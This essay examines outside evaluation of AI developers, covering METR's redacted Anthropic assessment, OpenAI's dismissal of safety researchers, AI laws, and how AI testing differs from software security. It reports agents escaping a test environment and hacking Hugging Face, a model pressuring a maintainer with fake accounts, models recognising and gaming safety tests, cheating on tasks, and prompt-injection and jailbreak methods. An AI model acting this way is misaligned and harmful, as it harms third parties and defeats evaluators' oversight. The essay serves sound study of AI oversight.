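METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on far more private information to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

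METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows. By contrast, the October review rested on one internal document and contained no redactions. Evaluators with deeper access may learn much more but be less able to give readers proof of what they found.

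Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The amount of redaction therefore depends partly on the subject. The speed of a company's research is close to a trade secret, whereas a description of how its model misbehaves may be less useful to a competitor.

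The private evidence changed what the public learned. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

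In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

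METR has called a report "far from adequate", which counts against the harshest version of this criticism. But in March, October and November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. We would expect that agreement if the risk really was low, but also if friendly relations made evaluators slightly too generous. No published review has yet involved an evaluator who thought the risk was high and a company that disagreed, which would be the hardest test of the arrangement.

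### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

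OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what the three had shared.

The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers write in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026)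 reports that the three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both could be partly true, since a company may have a legitimate rule about confidential material, and an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator may reasonably read it differently. But an honest misunderstanding is hardly more reassuring to someone considering such a job. Researchers who can't tell in advance which answers to an evaluator will get them fired are safest saying little.

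There is no evidence yet on whether the dismissals have deterred people. The dismissals may push some researchers towards independent organisations, where OpenAI can't dismiss them. That would ease METR's shortage of experienced staff, but it could leave fewer knowledgeable people inside OpenAI for METR to question. The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors about five weeks later, so the dismissals did not end its policy of admitting outsiders.

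### What the law requires

Security regulation increased hiring most where companies faced large fines, and created a good deal of paperwork along the way. The main measures on advanced AI differ a lot in how much outside evaluation they demand:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Signatories promise independent tests of the most advanced models, with exceptions |
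| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus a state office to oversee developers |
| Amodei's proposals | Not law | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies would become compulsory |

The EU code is the only one of the first three that creates much paid work for evaluators. It gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. The second exception could matter a good deal while experienced evaluators are scarce. Signatories also promise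 to give some independent evaluators free access after release, which helps those who already have funding but doesn't provide any.

SB 53 requires disclosure more than evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that the evaluators did very little. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before the bill passed.

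SB 53 offers some protection from dismissal. If an employee who works on the most serious risks reports a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, the company may not punish them for it. The list doesn't include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR something the company considers confidential can't count on this part of the law, even if the company invited METR in.

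As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. Its new office, inside the state's financial regulator, may employ people who understand AI evaluation, but the Act doesn't require companies to hire any.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes much further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would come closest to guaranteeing evaluators both work and access, and a bad result would have consequences that the company didn't choose.

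*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company helps to write its own rules. Large firms can bear fixed compliance costs more easily, and heavier British data protection fines seem to have reduced the number of new firms in the industries the regulator watched most closely. But rules limited to frontier companies would spare most start-ups. The greater danger may be that frontier companies choose their own evaluators and define what counts as a good evaluation.

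An earlier dispute gives the charge some support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. So a federal law could require more evaluation while removing state protections, such as California's for employees who report dangers.

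### The auditor's problem

For about ninety years, American companies that sell shares to the public have needed an independent audit of their accounts, which guarantees demand for financial auditors. Anthropic filed papers in October to become such a company. If it does, the law will require it to have an auditor, whereas METR examines its models by invitation.

Guaranteed demand didn't make auditors independent, because the companies they audited still chose and paid them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Andersen soon followed. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the same clients, and created a board to inspect them. Accenture's position, as both Anthropic's evaluator and a major customer,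 would worry anyone who remembers that history. (Accenture was itself once Andersen's consulting arm.)

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much the central fund contributed by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about misalignment.

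Evaluators who depend on companies for access also get less credit for honest work. Suppose that half of all companies' safety reports are sound, and that an evaluator who doesn't fear losing access endorses 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones. An endorsement then raises a reader's confidence that a report is sound from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%. If an evaluator who fears losing access endorses 95% of the sound reports and 70% of the unsound ones, an endorsement raises that confidence to only 58%. The second evaluator may be just as able, but readers have little reason to value its endorsement.

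Donors fund METR, so it doesn't depend on the companies it evaluates for income, as auditors do, but it can still lose access. A law could protect that access, for instance by preventing a company from removing an evaluator without a regulator's consent. It would be harder for a law to give evaluators an equivalent of the agreed rules that accountants use to decide whether a company's accounts are right.

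Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for this reason that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and they cannot easily tell whether a model that does well on an alignment test has merely learned to pass it. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

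In its November assessment, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If Congress made such assessments compulsory now, evaluators would have plenty of work. But a company that disliked a finding could often point to another reasonable reading of the same evidence, and the evaluator would have no accepted standard for rejecting that reading.

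## Where does the comparison with software security break down?

AI evaluators lack accepted standards partly because harmful behaviour by an AI system often doesn't break any definite rule. This is the first of six differences from software security, and each makes some of the mechanisms that raised security researchers' standing less effective for AI evaluators.

### Flaws that break no rule

A software vulnerability lets someone read, change or run something without permission, and whoever finds it can prove it exists by exploiting it. Whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine is a flaw, however, depends on who is asking and why, and on what the developer meant the product to do. The same answer may help a nurse and endanger someone in despair, and training the model to withhold it from the person in despair may make it withhold the answer from the nurse too.

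This affects bounties and CVE numbers most, because both need somebody to declare a report valid. Piao and colleagues describe two views of the problem. One is that AI flaws are new in kind, because they exploit patterns that a model learned from data and that nobody wrote down. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker extracted it from a database or a chatbot. The second view works for leaks but doesn't help when a model recommends the wrong dose of medicine.

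The definition of a software vulnerability is less clear than it looks, though. The CVE list has an entry for a function that runs commands, even though it was designed to do that, and MITRE and curl's maintainers have disagreed about what should get a CVE number. AI developers can also write rules for how a model should behave where none exist. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start work when a company first proposes a product, by asking everyone involved what the system must never do. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude includes a standard that testers can check a model against. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the passage, which asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

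The problem is smaller for AI agents in one respect. They act on other people's computers, where the existing rules about permission apply, so some of their actions are clearly flaws even without a theory of good behaviour. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

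### Repairs that only change the odds

Some software flaws can be fixed completely. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website field meant for a name or address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it may never have a complete fix. For example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it, and the system does. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no inherent division between instructions and data. For this reason, David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

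Retraining a model has a similar limit. It makes a bad answer less likely on prompts like the ones the developers tried, and may leave it just as likely on others or make some other behaviour worse. Suppose that retraining cuts the rate of a dangerous answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. If ten million people a day ask that kind of question, a hundred of them still get the dangerous answer. Confirming the improvement is laborious too. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

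(1 − p)^n

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and the result holds only for prompts of the kind tested.

An attacker can choose the prompt and keep trying. If each independent attempt works 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

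This weakens every reward that depends on closing a flaw. Project Zero can publish how long a vendor took to fix a flaw because the fix has a completion date. Coordinated disclosure also relies on that date, since the finder normally keeps the flaw private until then.

Still, an incomplete repair can be very useful. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The people who repair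 safeguards could take credit for the extra time an attacker needs, provided that good testers measure it.

David C's main advice is to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds. For instance, while an AI system is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more power than the stranger. Ordinary software can enforce this limit, and programmers can patch that software. The difficulty of repairing AI systems therefore weakens the case for rewarding people for each flaw they find, but strengthens the case for rewarding builders. Ross Anderson's argument about bug hunting also supports rewarding builders in software security.

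### Models that nobody can take home

L0pht's members took Microsoft's products apart on their own computers, so Microsoft could not stop them by withdrawing permission. The strongest AI models, however, run on their developers' servers. A developer can close a tester's account, or change the model so that nobody can reproduce an earlier finding. This makes it harder for outsiders to build a reputation before being invited, as L0pht did.

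AI developers can leave even a government out of testing. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The interruption was short, as AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the year.

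But a lot of conventional software also runs on company servers. Outsiders can't run Google Search on their own computers, so Google's bounty gave strangers permission to attack it. Researchers can also download open models and study them as L0pht studied Windows. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Such work can reveal a lot about how models fail, but not whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous. To establish that, outsiders need the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic, which a law or contract could provide.

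The loss of publication is harder to compensate for. A published software exploit is most dangerous before users install the patch. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, the explanation is still dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. People who find the most serious flaws therefore can't responsibly threaten to publish everything, which is the threat that gave Bugtraq its power over vendors.

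People who find a flaw could still publish the fact that it exists. The companies' confidentiality agreements often prevent even that, but the agreements are a choice. Katie Moussouris, who helped to establish coordinated disclosure, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell a company about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to let finders warn governments and other affected companies, which would restore some outside pressure without revealing how to exploit the flaw.

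### Models that recognise tests

A copy of curl runs the same code in a laboratory as in a hospital, so a test of one copy is good evidence about the others. An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so its test results may be weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to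 nearly the American level within a few months.

The models in these experiments were asked directly whether they were being evaluated, but models also consider this without being asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in one test, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) puts the figure at 96% of runs.

This could make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose that half of all models are well behaved and always pass a test. Suppose also that a badly behaved model passes 10% of the time when it takes the test for real use, and 90% of the time when it recognises the test. If q is its overall chance of passing, a pass raises an observer's confidence that a model is well behaved from 50% to 1/(1 + q):

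| Share of tests that a badly behaved model recognises | Its chance of passing (q) | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 43% | 44% | 69% |
| 96% | 87% | 54% |

The last row is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity. It is the share of transcripts in which they connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The share for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

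Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better if the stated purpose was correct and for worse if it was wrong.

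A small experiment on one newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The finding may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line told the model roughly what the benchmark measured.

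A test that a model fails keeps more of its value as evidence than one that it passes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs in AISI's July exercises. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test is at least as worrying as one that correctly recognises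 a test.

A model's ability to recognize tests mainly weakens independent evaluation. Even if a law guaranteed evaluators money, access and the right to publish, they might still not know what a passing result means.

Security does have a precedent in malicious software, which often checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and does nothing suspicious if it is. Analysts respond by making their machines look ordinary. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a similar approach for AI, in which developers take real conversations, remove identifying details, keep the opening and have the new model write the next reply, so that the test closely resembles real use. This method works best for common problems. If one conversation in ten million offers an opportunity to do serious harm, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing none.

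Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study had an internal signal that helped distinguish test prompts from real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can do this with an open model, but they again need the developer's consent to do it with the strongest models.

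### Safety work that companies already want

Anderson argued that software companies neglected security because their customers bore much of the loss. AI companies have a more direct reason to pay for some kinds of safety work, because a coding agent that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A prize or fellowship for making agents more obedient may therefore fund work that companies would have done anyway.

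Companies can also profit from evaluation that reassures people more than it should. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast when their models withstand outside red teaming. Yet according to Majumdar and colleagues, the field has not agreed on what red teaming should cover or how to judge it. Most tests are in English only, and many examine a model without the products that contain it. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even if they tested very little. If evaluators gained prestige without improving their methods, such announcements would only become more persuasive.

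Companies also commission penetration tests to have a report to show customers, so security work overlaps with commercial interests too. The overlap is partly good news, because donors and prize committees can leave the profitable work to companies and concentrate on work that doesn't help sell a product, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Evaluators can also decline to offer reassurance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, citing an Anthropic document, mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Such a refusal protects the value of the evaluator's other assessments.

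### Too few disasters to learn from

Software security improved partly because so much went wrong. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites were protected. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to safer default settings, and the flaw is now rare. Other improvements also depended on failures. Notification laws had an effect because there were breaches to disclose, breaches led companies to advertise for security staff, and Heartbleed brought money to OpenSSL.

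Everyday AI flaws provide plenty of this feedback. The worst harms, such as an epidemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help, may be rare or unprecedented, and the first might be too destructive to serve as a lesson. In that case, rewards that depend on past losses would come too late.

Near misses are the best available substitute. AISI's July incident caused no real-world harm, but the institute published a report about it within weeks and has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. AISI also describes a test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems and triggered a security alert. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and turned the failures into new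 tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

Regulators could require companies to report near misses, as they already require reports of breaches. But companies can report only the near misses that somebody notices, and those reports are most informative about similar failures. If models become better at avoiding detection, the number of reported near misses could fall while the danger rises.

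### What security lacked at the start

Many of these objections compare AI with software security as it is now, after decades of argument. In the 1990s, one flaw could have three names, Microsoft often ignored people who reported flaws, and researchers had little protection from prosecution. CERT/CC began taking reports in 1988, but it was 2022 before the Justice Department promised not to charge good-faith researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. AI's secretive bounties and missing standards may be signs of a young field.

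This is a good reply to the differences that people created, but it doesn't remove the ones that come from the technology:

| Difference | What institutions could change | What comes from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Developers could publish rules that testers can check | The same answer can help one person and harm another |
| Repair | Testers could agree on how to measure the effort needed to break a safeguard | Current language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data |
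| Access and publication | Laws and contracts could guarantee access and limit secrecy | Some answers stay dangerous after a fix |
| Test recognition | Companies could give evaluators realistic data and access to models' internals | Newer models are better at recognising tests |
| Incentives | Outside funders could pay for unprofitable work and independent testing | Very little |
| Feedback | Regulators could require reports of near misses | The gravest harms may be too rare to learn from |

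Institutions could remove most of the differences in access and incentives. They can reduce the other four but probably not eliminate them. Test recognition is the most urgent of these because each generation of models has been better at detecting when it is being tested. Security researchers could take decades to win legal protection and establish a common list of flaws because Windows did not get better at detecting L0pht's tests during that time.
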